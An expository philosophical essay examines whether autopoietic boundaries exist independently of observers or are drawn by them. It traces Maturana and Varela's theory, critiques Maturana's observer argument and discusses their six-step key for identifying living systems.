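# Whether autopoietic boundaries are observer-independent or drawn by an observer

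## Autopoiesis and two claims about its boundary

Autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "production", is a theory of what makes something alive. It holds that a living system is a network of processes that produces its own components and, by doing so, separates itself from its surroundings. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory in Santiago at the start of the 1970s, with the single cell as their main example. They claimed that a living system sets its own boundary, regardless of who observes it. They also claimed that people can only describe a system as observers, and that it is observers who distinguish a thing from its background. Both claims appear in the same book, and it is not obvious that both can be true.

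### Where the idea came from

In his introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), Maturana recalls that the medical students he taught at the University of Chile in the 1960s kept asking him what began when living systems began and has stayed the same ever since. He could not answer. He tried listing features such as reproduction, heredity, growth and irritability, but to know when the list was complete, he would have had to know already what a living system was.

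Scientists still usually answer the question "what is life?" with a list. Randall Beer's *A Factory that Makes Itself* sorts their answers into two classes, those that list the material ingredients of living things and those that list what living things typically do, from metabolism to evolution. Maturana instead wanted to describe how the parts of a living thing relate to one another. By 1969 he was speaking of systems defined by the circular production of their own components. His first long statement of the view, *Biology of Cognition* (1970), does not contain the word "autopoiesis". He coined it after a friend told him about an essay on Don Quixote, who has to choose between the path of arms (*praxis*) and the path of letters (*poiesis*).

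Varela thought that if circular organization was enough to characterize living systems, it should be possible to state it more formally. He and Maturana wrote a long essay, which came out in Chile in 1972 as *De Máquinas y Seres Vivos*. Varela's *Autopoiesis* (1974), a ten-page English paper written with Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, followed in the journal *BioSystems* and added a computer simulation of a minimal case. The 1980 book printed the long essay in English alongside Maturana's 1970 essay.

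### The definition, piece by piece

A bacterium is the easiest thing to test the definition on. Ben Shirt-Ediss's thesis, *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), lists what anyone can observe about one. It has a definite location, absorbs nutrients and excretes waste. It makes most of its components, including its DNA, its proteins and the membrane around it, from simple materials such as glucose and salts. It works only as an organized whole. If it is put through a blender, the resulting paste has the same chemical composition, but nothing in it is alive.

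Maturana and Varela chose the word "machine" deliberately when they defined an autopoietic machine. They meant that only ordinary physical processes operate in a living thing, and that the relations among its parts make it the kind of thing it is. What the parts are made of matters only insofar as it allows those relations to hold.

The machine is "a network of processes of production (transformation and destruction) of components". In the bacterium, the components are molecules, and the processes are the reactions that build them, alter them and break them down. For instance, the cell copies a gene into RNA and uses the RNA to assemble an enzyme. The network consists of these reactions, so even a complete list of the molecules would not describe it.

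The definition then sets two conditions for the components. The first is that they must "continuously regenerate and realize the network of processes" that produced them. An enzyme, for example, is produced by earlier reactions and speeds up others in the same network, some of which lead to more enzymes. Most of the complex molecules in a cell have half-lives far shorter than the life of the organism, as Shirt-Ediss points out, so the cell has to keep replacing them. If the reactions stop, the network is gone, even while all the molecules are still there.

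The other condition concerns the boundary, although the word "boundary" does not occur in it. The components must make the machine "a concrete unity in the space in which they exist", and they do this by "specifying the topological domain" in which the network runs. Topology here means which molecules are close enough to react with which. The bacterium produces the lipids and proteins of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and small molecules close enough together to react and produce more membrane. Maturana and Varela use this condition to exclude autocatalytic reactions (reactions whose products speed up their own production) that take place in a container, because the reactions did not make the container that determines where they happen.

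*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) reduces the minimal case to three processes: food diffuses in, a metabolic reaction network runs on it, and the boundary is maintained. The network supplies the material for the boundary, and the boundary keeps the network's molecules close together. Because each makes the other possible, they form a small case of closure, the condition that every process in a set depends on, and supports, other processes in the set.

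### The car and the crystal

Maturana and Varela contrast the autopoietic machine with two things that do not meet the definition. One is a car. Its burning fuel moves the pistons, which turn the wheels, but none of these processes makes a piston. Other processes, in a factory, made the parts, and those processes do not depend on how the car is organized or whether it runs. The bacterium also takes in fuel, but it builds some of it into itself.

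The crystal fails for a different reason. It is a crystal because its components are arranged in a lattice, and a snapshot would show everything that matters about that arrangement. A snapshot of a bacterium would also show spatial relations, but Maturana and Varela hold that these cannot define the bacterium as autopoietic, because the production network keeps changing them.

They call a machine like the car allopoietic, meaning that its functioning produces something other than itself. A car factory, which makes cars rather than car factories, is perhaps a clearer example because its product is easier to name.

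### Unity, organization and structure

Maturana and Varela call anything that stands out from a background as one thing a unity, and they call the act or procedure that separates it from the background an operation of distinction. A bacterium under a microscope, a car, and a heap of sand that somebody points at are all unities in this sense. The observer can repeat the operation inside the unity and find components, such as the bacterium's enzymes, lipids and strands of DNA. In his introduction, Maturana reserves the terms organization and structure for unities with components.

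Organization is the set of relations among components that makes a system a member of its class. Structure is the actual components and relations in the system at a given time. If the glucose around a bacterium is replaced with lactose, the cell starts to make the enzyme that breaks lactose down. This changes the cell's structure but not its organization, since the network still produces the components that keep the network going. Putting the cell in a blender would leave its materials but destroy its organization. Maturana and Varela tie identity to organization, so a system can change its structure a great deal and remain the same system, but it becomes something else if it loses its organization.

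One organization can therefore have many structures. The introduction adds that an observer can also abstract different sets of relations from a single structure, and that each set defines a different class of thing. For example, an engineer who grows bacteria in a tank to make a drug may treat each cell as a converter that takes in sugar and puts out the drug. Maturana and Varela write that an observer can treat an autopoietic machine as an allopoietic one, but that doing so does not reveal its autopoietic organization.

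### Two things that "boundary" can mean

The bacterium has a physical boundary, its membrane. It also has a network boundary, which separates the processes that belong to the self-producing network from those that do not and need not follow any physical surface. Nathaniel Virgo of the Earth-Life Science Institute in Tokyo makes this distinction in his lecture slides *Towards an enactive origin of life* (2016), which put an unequal sign between "Physical Boundary" and "Operational Limits".

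The difference hardly matters for a reaction deep inside the cell, which is both within the membrane and plainly part of the network. Food is a harder case because it enters by diffusion, which in the three-process sketch is passive and supports the reaction network but gets no support in return. A strict reading of closure would therefore leave diffusion out of the network, even though the food ends up inside the membrane. One could object that food gets in only because the cell maintains a membrane with the right permeability, which would be a reason to count diffusion as part of the network.

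Bacteria that swim towards higher concentrations of glucose are an even harder case, because the glucose is outside them. Virgo counts motion and responses to stimuli as parts of the same network as the chemical reactions, so on his view the network need not end at the membrane. His paper *The necessity of extended autopoiesis* (2019) defends the general position that the network is distinct from the body and extends beyond it. In *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?* (2020), Villalobos and Razeto-Barry reply that this mistakes the definition, and they propose a more embodied version of the theory. The dispute is possible only because "boundary" can mean the limit of the network or the limit of the body.

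A system can also have definite members without making its own wall. Bich (2019), in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, considers a hypothetical set of catalysts from before the first cells, each helping to produce another, in a tiny pore in a rock. The set has closure, so there is a fact about which catalysts belong to it. But the only wall around it is the rock, which the catalysts did not help make, so Maturana and Varela's rule about containers would exclude it from the autopoietic class.

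Their text supports both readings of "boundary". They write that the cell "defines its physical boundaries" by producing the molecules that determine which components are neighbours. Elsewhere they write that autopoietic organization specifies "what pertains to it and what does not pertain to it", which sounds more like a network boundary.

### The two claims side by side

Maturana's 1970 essay opens its discussion of the observer with a flat statement: ["Anything said is said by an observer."](Maturana) 

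He repeats it in the 1980 introduction, with "everything" in place of "anything". He reasons that describing a thing requires someone to distinguish it from something else.

In their joint essay, Maturana and Varela take a different view of autopoietic machines, writing that "their operations specify their own boundaries in the processes of self-production". They think that a network that makes the components of its own boundary, as a bacterium does, doesn't need an observer to draw that boundary. An allopoietic machine, by contrast, is one "whose boundaries are defined by the observer", who decides where its inputs enter and its outputs leave. For example, the running of a car's engine doesn't settle whether the car includes the fuel in its tank or the trailer hitched behind it, so whoever describes the car has to decide.

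Each claim is plausible alone, but the two are hard to reconcile. A boundary separates a unity from a background, and Maturana describes this separation, which he calls an operation of distinction, as the basic cognitive operation that observers perform. If so, the bacterium's boundary seems to need an observer as much as the car's does, and the contrast between autopoietic and allopoietic machines disappears. If the bacterium instead has its boundary whether or not anyone looks, then at least one unity exists before any observer has distinguished it. Yet Maturana and Varela also write, in the same essay, that an explanation is always given by observers, and it is unclear from what position they could report on a boundary that does not depend on observation.

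In 1970 Maturana also wrote that the identity of a continuously changing unit "is maintained only with respect to the observer". The joint essay says that autopoietic machines have "an identity which is independent of their interactions with an observer". Both sentences are about identity, and on their face they contradict each other. This makes it harder to reconcile the two claims by saying that one is about speech and the other about cells, whose boundaries exist whether or not anyone describes them, though something like this may still be right.

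Later writers have kept both ideas. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) restates autopoiesis with a boundary that the system produces from within. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) discusses autopoiesis together with second-order cybernetics, the study of systems in which the observer's own act of distinction is part of the account. The editors of the 1980 book had already remarked on its "almost paradoxical posture", since it describes living systems in terms of what lies outside the domain of descriptions. Maturana also concedes in his introduction that the joint essay is "not fully clear" about how the observer statement bears on the difference between characterizing a system and describing it.

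## Maturana's argument that every unity is distinguished by an observer

Maturana came to his claim about observers through experiments on vision. In 1959 Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues published *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, a study of single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. They looked for the stimulus that made a fibre most active, then worked out which aspect of it mattered. This was mostly the pattern of local changes in light intensity, rather than the intensity itself. In this method, the experimenter starts with what is in front of the frog and asks how the nerve responds to it. In his introduction to Maturana and Varela's 1980 book, Maturana recalls that he and Jerome Lettvin had assumed an objective reality that was independent of the animal and that the animal could perceive.

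### Colour vision and the closed nervous system

The assumption caused no trouble when Maturana went on to study how pigeons see form, but it caused serious trouble in 1964, when he, Samy Frenk and Gabriela Uribe turned to colour. If colour perception recorded the light, each wavelength should produce a particular pattern of activity in the retina, and that pattern should produce a particular colour. The group could not find this correspondence. Mingers (1991), in *The Cognitive Theories of Maturana and Varela*, explains that different kinds of light could produce the same nervous activity, while the same wavelength could lead people to see different colours. The geometry of the object in view also affected how the retinal cells responded.

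The group then stopped trying to match retinal activity to the light and matched it to the colour that the subject reported seeing. To do so they had to describe the activity of the cells without mentioning the stimulus, and to treat the subject's report as if it stood for the state of the whole nervous system. Maturana says that this allowed them to generate the observer's entire range of colours. They published the result in 1968, in what he calls "a very unknown article". (A bibliography, the Observer Web's *Humberto Maturana*, gives it a title about the primate retina, although Mingers describes the work as a study of pigeons.)

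Maturana concluded from this work that the nervous system operates as a closed network, in which each state of activity arises from earlier activity and leads to more. The outside world can trigger a change in the network, but the network's own structure determines what the change will be. Mingers gives the example of touching a hot plate. An observer sees a plate and a hand moving away from it. In the nervous system, activity in sensory neurons leads to activity in motor neurons, a muscle contracts, and the sensory activity dies down. The plate enters this loop only as something between the motor end and the sensory end. Mingers adds that synapses are also gaps between neurons, so the gap that contains the plate is not different in principle. Maturana also held that nothing in the operation of such a network distinguishes perception from hallucination. He concluded that perception specifies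 a reality rather than grasping one that is already there.

The experiments do not support a conclusion that strong. Land (1977), in *The Retinex Theory of Color Vision*, proposed that the colours people see are independent of the amount of light reaching the eye but correlate with the reflectance of objects, the proportion of light that their surfaces send back. A lemon sends different light to the eye under a lamp than in daylight, but its reflectance stays the same and it looks yellow in both. If Land is right, colour does have a counterpart outside the animal, and Maturana's group missed it because they were looking at wavelength. Their finding about geometry fits this explanation, since a visual system can separate a surface's reflectance from the lighting only by comparing light from different parts of a scene.

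The match between retinal activity and reported colour doesn't settle much either, because it would also be expected if the eye informs the brain about surfaces, with the retina lying between the two. Hallucination may show that a network's activity is not enough to establish whether a plate is present, but a real plate still has a temperature that the neurons did not produce. The colour work does support the more modest claim that how people divide up colours depends partly on how they are built. An animal with different retinal cells would sort the same lemons and limes differently.

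### Simple and composite unities

By 1980 Maturana held that, in general, the operation of distinction by which an observer separates a unity from its background also gives both of them their properties. The result is a simple unity, a thing considered as a whole. For example, someone who watches a bacterium under a weak microscope may see only a speck that drifts towards glucose. The speck has a position, a speed and a direction, and the observer does not yet need to think of it as having parts.

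Once the observer distinguishes components inside the speck, it becomes a composite unity. Maturana insists that the observer can go back to treating the bacterium as simple at any time, and that the two treatments concern different domains. The whole bacterium swims and meets other bacteria, while its enzymes react with the molecules next to them. It makes sense to ask how the composite bacterium comes to swim, but Maturana thinks the question doesn't apply to the simple one, whose properties the observer specifies by distinguishing it.

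Maturana also uses the account to explain what an observer adds to a description. Suppose that molecule A acts on B, B acts on C, and so the cell makes less of D. An observer who sees the whole cell may say that A controls the production of D, but each molecule interacts only with its neighbours. He concludes that control, regulation and function are relations that observers specify when they describe the parts by reference to the whole. This is a useful warning for biologists, and one can accept it without accepting that the cell itself depends on being described.

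### The standard observer and objectivity in parentheses

In *Biology of Language* (1978), Maturana extends the account to science. A scientist observes a phenomenon, proposes a system that could generate it, works out what else that system would do, and checks whether this happens. An observer carries out each of these steps and needs certain abilities to do so. Maturana therefore holds that a scientific statement is valid for a "standard observer", meaning anyone who can carry out the operations that produce it. For instance, the statement that bacteria have membranes is valid for anyone who can prepare a cell and use an electron microscope. He thinks scientists forget this observer because they all share the same abilities, and so they attribute to reality features of their descriptions that come from themselves.

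The theory does not justify believing whatever one likes, because it appeals to a standard observer. Two people who disagree about the membrane can check it again under the microscope, and the result does not depend on which of them looks. Scientific statements are public in this sense, and Maturana denies only that they are independent of observers altogether.

During the 1980s Maturana presented this as a choice between two ways of explaining. *Distinguishing the Observer* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) describes a chart he often showed in lectures, which had explanations that rely on objectivity on the left and explanations that do without it on the right. On the right, Maturana puts objectivity "in parentheses", and the only realities are those that observers bring forth by making distinctions. He regarded the choice as a matter of emotion.

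Whitaker (2000), in the introductory *Tutorial 2*, warns against reading this as a denial that anything exists outside the observer. On his reading, a person who puts objectivity in parentheses accepts that what lies outside the observer matters, and rejects only the idea that anyone can know it independently of the observer's biology. This position is much weaker than the one on von Glasersfeld's version of the chart. Some of Maturana's own sentences support the weaker position, and others support the stronger one.

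### The argument in four steps

Put together from the texts of 1970, 1978 and 1980, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Every statement has a speaker.
2. To speak of a unity, the speaker has to distinguish it from something else.
3. Distinguishing a unity gives it its properties.
4. So the unity exists only in the domain of the observer who distinguishes it.

Nobody is likely to dispute Maturana's first step, that an observer makes every description, but not much follows from it. The thing described can still exist independently of the observer, as rain does of the person who writes the weather report.

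The second step, which Maturana had already taken in 1970, is also reasonable, but "distinguish" can mean two things. A geologist who distinguishes two layers of rock notices a difference that was already there, whereas a surveyor who marks out a plot in an empty field creates the division. Maturana tends to use verbs such as "cleave" and "sever", which fit the surveyor's sense. But the second step is only obviously true in the geologist's sense, since to talk about a bacterium one has to be able to tell it from the water, but one need not have created the difference.

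The third step has a similar ambiguity. An observer chooses which properties to use in picking something out, and may follow a bacterium by its shape, its movement or a fluorescent dye. It doesn't follow that the bacterium has a shape because somebody picked it out that way. Maturana writes that the properties of a composite unity as a whole arise from its organization, and that the properties of its components realize them. A bacterium would then be able to swim because of how its parts work together. He could reply that the components are also unities, with properties that come from further distinctions. But the last stage in his own description of science is to look for the predicted phenomenon, and sometimes the scientist doesn't find it. If all properties came from distinctions, it would be hard to explain how a prediction could fail.

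Maturana answers that predictions succeed because the people who make them are structurally coupled to their medium, meaning that a history of interactions has fitted their structure to their surroundings. Predictions fail, he says, when they call for operations outside the domain in which people made them. He may well be right, but he also says that the medium operates as "an independent dynamic system" and selects which changes an organism actually goes through. It could hardly do that if it existed only in the observer's descriptions.

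The argument fails at the fourth step. In 1978 Maturana states the conclusion without qualification, writing that if nobody performs a distinction, "the entity that this distinction would specify does not exist". But the earlier steps are about speaking, distinguishing and describing, not existence. The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that nothing exists unless somebody distinguishes it, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

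The Australian philosopher David Stove called an inference much like this one the worst argument in the world. Its premise is that we can know things only as they are related to us, or only under our own concepts, and its conclusion is that we cannot know things as they are in themselves. Stove objected that the premise is a tautology. People know whatever they know by whatever means they have of knowing it, and no conclusion about the limits of knowledge follows from that. He was criticizing idealist philosophers, not Maturana, but the objection applies to Maturana too. People describe whatever they describe in their own terms, and this leaves open whether the thing was there before they described it. Maturana's argument is weaker in one respect, because its conclusion is about what exists, while the arguments Stove criticized had conclusions about what we can know.

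The bacterium that causes plague killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, but nobody distinguished it until 1894. Maturana could correctly point out that this statement comes from an observer living after 1894, but that concerns when people became able to make the statement, which was centuries after the deaths.

Mingers (2014), in *Systems Thinking, Critical Realism and Philosophy*, makes a related criticism of both Maturana and the systems theorist Peter Checkland. He grants that people experience the world only through their senses and language, and that nobody can prove that a particular system exists, but he denies that this is a reason to say it doesn't exist. Following the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, he calls this mistake the "epistemic fallacy", which means treating questions about what exists as questions about what we know. Mingers proposes to judge existence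 by causal effects instead, and by that test the plague bacterium existed long before anyone saw it. He also thinks Maturana's view would make systems theory pointless. Scientists introduced ideas such as negative feedback to explain puzzling behaviour in organisms, and feedback can explain that behaviour only if it really occurs in them.

The fourth step could be defended as true by definition. Maturana traces "reality" to the Latin *res*, "thing", and defines a thing as what results from an operation of distinction. By that definition, there are no things without distinctions. But the plague bacterium was already dividing inside fleas and people before 1894, and the definition changes only what we may call it during that time.

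Maturana also compares human beings to pharmacologists who detect a hormone by the changes it causes in a female rabbit. Nobody supposes that these changes resemble the hormone, and he thinks all our knowledge is of this kind, with us in the rabbit's place. The comparison counts against the idea that perception gives us copies of things, but very little against the idea that the things exist, since the rabbit would not have changed without the hormone in the sample.

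Whitaker attributes a more cautious position to Maturana, who sometimes states it himself. In a 1988 paper that von Glasersfeld quotes, Maturana writes that an observer "has no operational basis" for claims about objects as if they existed independently of what the observer does. Someone who holds this position should not say that an entity doesn't exist until an observer distinguishes it, because that is also a claim about what is true independently of observers. The position is defensible, but it is about what people are entitled to assert. It doesn't rule out that a bacterium has a boundary of its own, so it doesn't conflict with Maturana and Varela's claim about autopoietic machines.

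### Observers who are themselves living systems

Critics have more often attacked the theory as circular. Maturana wrote in 1970 that the observer is a human being and therefore a living system, and that whatever is true of living systems is also true of the observer. A living system is a unity, and a unity is something an observer distinguishes. Living systems and observers therefore each seem to require the other to exist first.

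In a 1988 passage that von Glasersfeld reproduces, the German brain researcher Gerhard Roth argues that Maturana contradicts himself by trying to combine two approaches. The first starts with the observer and the conditions of observation, and arrives at a theory of living systems as things that observers construct. The second starts with an objective account of how living systems work and arrives, by way of the brain, at a theory of the observer. Roth thinks the two conflict because the first treats organisms as products of cognition and the second treats them as its cause. He says that the organism we describe in biology cannot be the same as the organism that makes our describing possible.

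Maturana knew that his theory was circular and did not regard this as a fault. At the start of the 1970 essay he says that the validity of anything he says rests on the validity of the whole theory, which explains why he can say it. In *Biology of Language* he invites the reader to join him as a "super-observer", who can see both what goes on inside people and how they interact. He admits that no human being can occupy that position, but argues that nothing is lost when the super-observer becomes an ordinary observer again, because people can observe themselves and each other through language. In the 1980 introduction he writes that mind and matter, metaphorically speaking, create each other, and that this "is not a paradox".

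Von Glasersfeld, a philosopher who held that people construct their knowledge from their own experience, defends Maturana on similar grounds. He thinks it unreasonable to ask where a circular theory begins. He compares Maturana to a walker in fog on a glacier who, after some hours, finds his own footprints. Only someone above the fog could say where the walk started, and in von Glasersfeld's view nobody can get above it. He also denies that Maturana placed the organism in an objective world, as Roth supposes. If everything said is said by an observer, that includes everything Maturana says about organisms and brains.

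Von Glasersfeld acknowledges limits to this defence. It took him more than ten years to work out how the observer could emerge from Maturana's biology, and he calls his solution, in which observers arise by distinguishing themselves, a personal interpretation. He finds nothing in Maturana about where the necessary consciousness comes from. He also concedes that coherence is not enough to recommend a philosophical system, since Leibniz's theory of monads was perfectly coherent but nobody could apply it. Shkliarevsky (2007), in *The Paradox of Observing, Autopoiesis, and The Future of Social Sciences*, examines Maturana along with Jürgen Habermas, Niklas Luhmann and Loet Leydesdorff, and still finds the prospects for resolving the paradox of observing problematic.

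Von Glasersfeld's defence works against the objection that Maturana uses his own cognition to explain cognition, but not against another version of the objection. The first version is not serious, because eye doctors use their eyes to study eyes and nobody thinks this discredits them. An explanation that is circular in this way can still be informative as long as it can turn out to be wrong, and the standard observer's procedures allow for that.

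The other version concerns the order in which things came to exist. In the 1970 essay, Maturana describes living systems without nervous systems, the evolution of nervous systems, and the emergence of organisms that can use language and so become observers. On this account, living systems existed for a very long time before anyone could distinguish them. But if a living system exists only once an observer has distinguished it, the first observer's ancestors did not exist until that observer, or a later one, distinguished them. Maturana adds that an observer cannot exist alone, because language takes at least two, but the same problem arises for the ancestors of two observers. Replying that a circle has no beginning does not help, because the ancestors came first in evolution. To solve the problem, Maturana would have to give up the fourth step of the argument, and with it the claim that undistinguished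 entities do not exist.

Maturana may already have left himself room to do so. In the introduction to Maturana and Varela's book, shortly after repeating that everything said is said by an observer, he writes that an operation of distinction is also a prescription for a procedure. The procedure severs a unity from its background, whether it is carried out by an observer "or by another entity". He does not say which other entities he means. A centrifuge that spins bacteria out of a broth seems to qualify, and so might a bacterium that builds a membrane between itself and the broth.

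A few lines later he writes that a unity that an observer distinguishes exists, strictly, as a description in that observer's cognitive domain. The two passages are compatible if the second covers only the distinctions that observers make. There could then be unities that no observer had distinguished, including the ancestors of the first observers. A bacterium would be one if its own chemistry carries out the procedure.

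## The argument that a living system specifies its own boundary

Maturana's suggestion that something other than an observer might make a distinction has a precedent in his joint essay with Varela. They write that an operation of distinction defines any unity, and that in an autopoietic system "its autopoiesis constitutes the operation of distinction that defines it". If so, the reactions that build a bacterium's membrane already separate the bacterium from the water, which is part of what a biologist does at the microscope.

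The biologist also knows what lies outside the bacterium's boundary, but the bacterium does not. Maturana and Varela write, "There is no specification in the cell of what it is not." The reactions produce the cell's own proteins and lipids, and the outside is whatever is left. When they say that a living system "specifies" its boundary, they mean that its operation produces the boundary and keeps it in place.

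### Individuality without inputs or outputs

Maturana and Varela classify autopoietic machines as homeostatic, meaning that they hold some variable steady, as a heater with a thermostat holds a temperature. In an autopoietic machine, that variable is the machine's own organization. A bacterium, for example, survives a change only if its self-producing network keeps working. Maturana and Varela therefore argue that the bacterium's individuality does not depend on an observer.

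One could object that anything stops being what it was when it loses its defining organization. Proponents of this argument agree, but reply that living systems are peculiar because they disintegrate whenever this happens. A car with a seized engine stays in one piece, and its owner can decide whether it is still a car. When a bacterium's reactions stop for good, nothing repairs the membrane, and the contents eventually mix with the water. The dead bacterium may keep its shape for a while, but it does disintegrate, whatever an observer calls it.

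Maturana and Varela also claim that autopoietic machines have no inputs or outputs. They don't deny that a bacterium absorbs glucose and excretes waste, but they argue that these exchanges don't define it. An engineer who defines an amplifier by stating which output goes with which input also decides where the amplifier begins and ends. In a bacterium, however, the same dose of glucose can set off different series of changes on different occasions, and the changes have in common only that they preserve the bacterium's organization. A biologist can still plot the response against the dose, but Maturana and Varela say that the plot belongs to the domain in which someone observes the bacterium.

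If this is right, nobody can find a bacterium's boundary by asking where its inputs enter. It doesn't follow that the bacterium has a boundary of its own, because a thing without inputs might have no definite boundary. To show that it has one, the argument has to rely on the fact that the bacterium produces its membrane.

The essay also considers a machine whose effects come back to it from outside. Suppose a machine M consists of a heater and its thermostat. M warms the air, and the warmer air makes the thermostat switch the heater off. Maturana and Varela hold that anyone who describes this loop is describing a larger machine, M′, which includes the air. On this rule, a homeostatic machine contains all its feedback, and if a loop seems to run outside it, somebody has drawn the boundary too tightly.

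The rule gives a reason to prefer one boundary over another, since a line around the heater alone leaves out half of the process that keeps the temperature steady. But it gives an awkward result for a bacterium that swims towards glucose. Its swimming changes the concentration at its receptors, which in turn changes how it swims, so the feedback loop passes through the water. By the same rule, the machine that steers is larger than the bacterium and includes the glucose.

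Maturana and Varela could answer that this larger machine is not autopoietic, because the bacterium doesn't produce the glucose or the water. That seems a good answer, but it means the rule gives the bacterium one boundary as something that steers and another as something that makes itself.

### The six-step key

The 1974 paper by Varela, Maturana and Uribe includes a six-step key for deciding whether something is an autopoietic system. The investigator takes the steps in order and stops at the first failure. Whitaker (2001), in *Autopoiesis Checklist*, quotes the steps and adds questions to help people apply them. He considers the key the most concise statement of the criteria in the core literature, but warns that being concise does not make it clear.

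At step 1 the investigator interacts with a unity to find out whether it has identifiable boundaries. If it has none, "we can say nothing" about it. Much of this depends on the investigator, who must supply a candidate and a way of interacting with it. A bacterium has an edge under a microscope, but not for someone who only measures the average sugar content of the flask. Given a suitable instrument, though, whether an edge shows up depends on the bacterium. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* describes the same sequence in general terms. An observer first distinguishes something, and may then identify it as a self if it appears to be involved in its own becoming.

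In step 2 the investigator looks for components, and in step 3 checks whether their properties allow the relations that determine how they interact and change. Whitaker explains this as requiring that the unity be as it is because of how its components are related, not simply because of what each is like. The weight of a heap of sand depends only on the weights of the grains, whereas a bacterium's swimming depends on how its parts fit together. The investigator chooses the level at which to look for components, such as atoms or molecules, but whether those components interact in the required way is a fact about the components.

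Step 4 is about who or what determines the boundary. The boundary's components must form it through "preferential neighborhood relations" and interactions among themselves, which follow from their own properties. Membrane lipids meet this condition because their tails avoid water and they line up side by side in a double layer. If an investigator instead picks out a bacterium plus the surrounding tenth of a millimetre of water, the candidate fails because its outermost water molecules interact with the molecules just beyond them exactly as they do with those inside. In such a case, according to the key, "you are determining its boundaries, not the unity itself".

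A drop of oil in water passes step 4. Its molecules stay together because of how they interact with one another and with the water, and its edge does not depend on who looks. So by the key's wording, the investigator does not determine the drop's boundary, although the drop is not autopoietic. In their joint essay, Maturana and Varela contrast machines that specify their own boundaries with machines whose boundaries the observer defines, which leaves no place for something like the drop, which has a definite edge but does not produce itself. Observer-independent edges are fairly common, and a living system is special because it makes the material of its edge.

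Step 5 requires that the unity's own components produce the components of its boundary, either from earlier products or from material that entered through the boundary. The oil drop fails because it does not make oil. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, reports a chemical system that comes closer. Pier Luigi Luisi's group made reverse micelles, which are tiny pockets of water surrounded by a layer of soap-like molecules, and a reaction in the water produced more of the molecules that form the layer.

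The investigator still has to decide what counts as production. A bacterium that takes in a fatty acid and builds it into a lipid passes, because the key allows for the coupling of elements that enter from outside. It is less clear whether a bacterium passes if it takes in a finished lipid and only inserts it into the membrane.

At step 6 the investigator applies the same test to all the other components. The system must produce them too, except those that take part in producing others as "necessary permanent constitutive components". The paper probably includes this exception because of its own computer simulation, in which a catalyst turns raw material into pieces of boundary but nothing makes the catalyst. Bacteria also need the exception to pass, since many of their enzymes work only with magnesium, which no cell can make. Individual magnesium ions come and go, so "permanent" would have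 to mean that some are always present.

Glucose that has just entered the cell is harder to classify. The bacterium did not make it and soon breaks it down. If the investigator counted it as a component at step 2, the bacterium might fail at step 6, and the sensible response would be to return to step 2 and exclude it.

The key therefore tests a boundary that an investigator proposes. Proposing the boundary doesn't make it pass, just as choosing to test whether 17 is prime doesn't make it prime. The key is somewhat less precise than a test for primes, because "component" and "production" are less clearly defined than "divisible". Two investigators who agree about every molecule could still disagree about the result if they used these words differently.

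### The mistaken observer

Maturana and Varela try to reconcile self-specified boundaries with the role of the observer in a passage about systems made up of several living things. If the relations that define such a system are not relations of production, they write, "it is not an autopoietic system and the observer is mistaken". The observer may think it is autopoietic because it lasts only as long as its members keep themselves going. A flock of starlings would be an example of such a system. The flock needs living birds, but it is defined by their flying together, which doesn't produce starlings.

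They add that to recognize an autopoietic system properly, an observer has to distinguish it "in the same domain in which it specifies" its limits. For a bacterium, that domain is the physical space in which its molecules interact. They think cells present no serious difficulty, because people can see the membrane, push against it and treat it with chemicals.

An observer can fail to distinguish the system in two ways. Someone who has not understood which relations of production make up the system may draw its boundary in a different space, and then "defines and operates with a different unity". An official who outlines all the plague bacteria in a city on a map as a single outbreak does this. The observer may also be biologically unable to interact with the system in the space where it exists, and so make no distinction at all.

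The second case is important because it is an autopoietic system that no observer has distinguished and that this observer never could. The essay still treats it as existing, which contradicts Maturana's 1978 statement that an entity does not exist unless someone performs the distinction that specifies it. The essay's position is better because it allows the plague bacterium to have had a boundary in the fourteenth century, when people had no means of finding it.

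On this account, the cell's reactions make its boundary, and an observer who wants to talk about the cell has to find it. In his 1997 restatement of the definition, Varela writes that the components constitute the system as a "distinguishable" unity. The word fits this reading because a bacterium can be distinguishable when nobody is distinguishing it, just as sugar is soluble even when it is dry.

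A boundary is not objective just because people can be mistaken about it. A farmer may believe that a field is in one county and learn from the land registry that it is in another, but the line between the counties exists only because officials drew it. The farmer's error shows that the line does not depend on the farmer, but the line may still depend on people in general.

To show that a bacterium's boundary is objective, one would have to show that the standard by which an observer can be wrong about it does not also come from observers. In part it does, since Maturana and Varela chose to define living systems by what they produce. But once that definition is fixed, the bacterium's chemistry determines whether anything meets it. A county boundary would move if officials changed their minds, whereas the bacterium's lipids would stay where they are even if every biologist changed their mind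 about autopoiesis. This difference supports the claim of objectivity better than the possibility of error does.

Maturana and Varela also allow an observer to draw boundaries other than the one they say is the system's own, even though they write of mistakes in this passage. The official with the map of the outbreak is mistaken only if the official also believes that the outbreak is a single autopoietic system.

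The argument that a living system specifies its own boundary also avoids a difficulty that *Morphological stability and identity in self-organizing systems* (2022) raises about observer-dependence. Many people accept that the boundaries in a description depend on the describer's purpose and convenience. But if the limits of the system itself depended on the observer, it would be contradictory to also assume that the system exists and that different people describe it. For example, an observer can be wrong about the limits of a bacterium only if those limits don't depend on the observer.

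The instruction to draw the distinction in the right domain is less helpful than it looks, however. An observer can identify that domain only after recognizing the relations of production, and can recognize those only after deciding what to count as a component. Two careful people who decided this differently could each accuse the other of picking out a different unity, and the passage gives no way to settle the disagreement.

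### From a boundary to a self

Varela later stated the objective side of the theory more strongly. In his 1997 paper, he describes an organism as a process that constitutes an identity. This process is always some form of operational closure, by which he means a circular linking of processes whose main effect is its own production. He says this addresses the matter "at an ontological level" because it concerns how a living system becomes a distinguishable entity, whatever molecules it consists of.

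Varela's second proposition is that this identity provides a point of reference for everything the organism interacts with. He separates the *environment*, the surroundings as an observer describes them, from the system's *world*, the surroundings as they matter to the organism. A physicist can describe a gradient of sucrose, the viscosity of the water and the beating of a bacterium's flagella without mentioning food. Sucrose is food only because the bacterium's metabolism uses it to keep going. So for Varela, the observer's description leaves out the organism's perspective.

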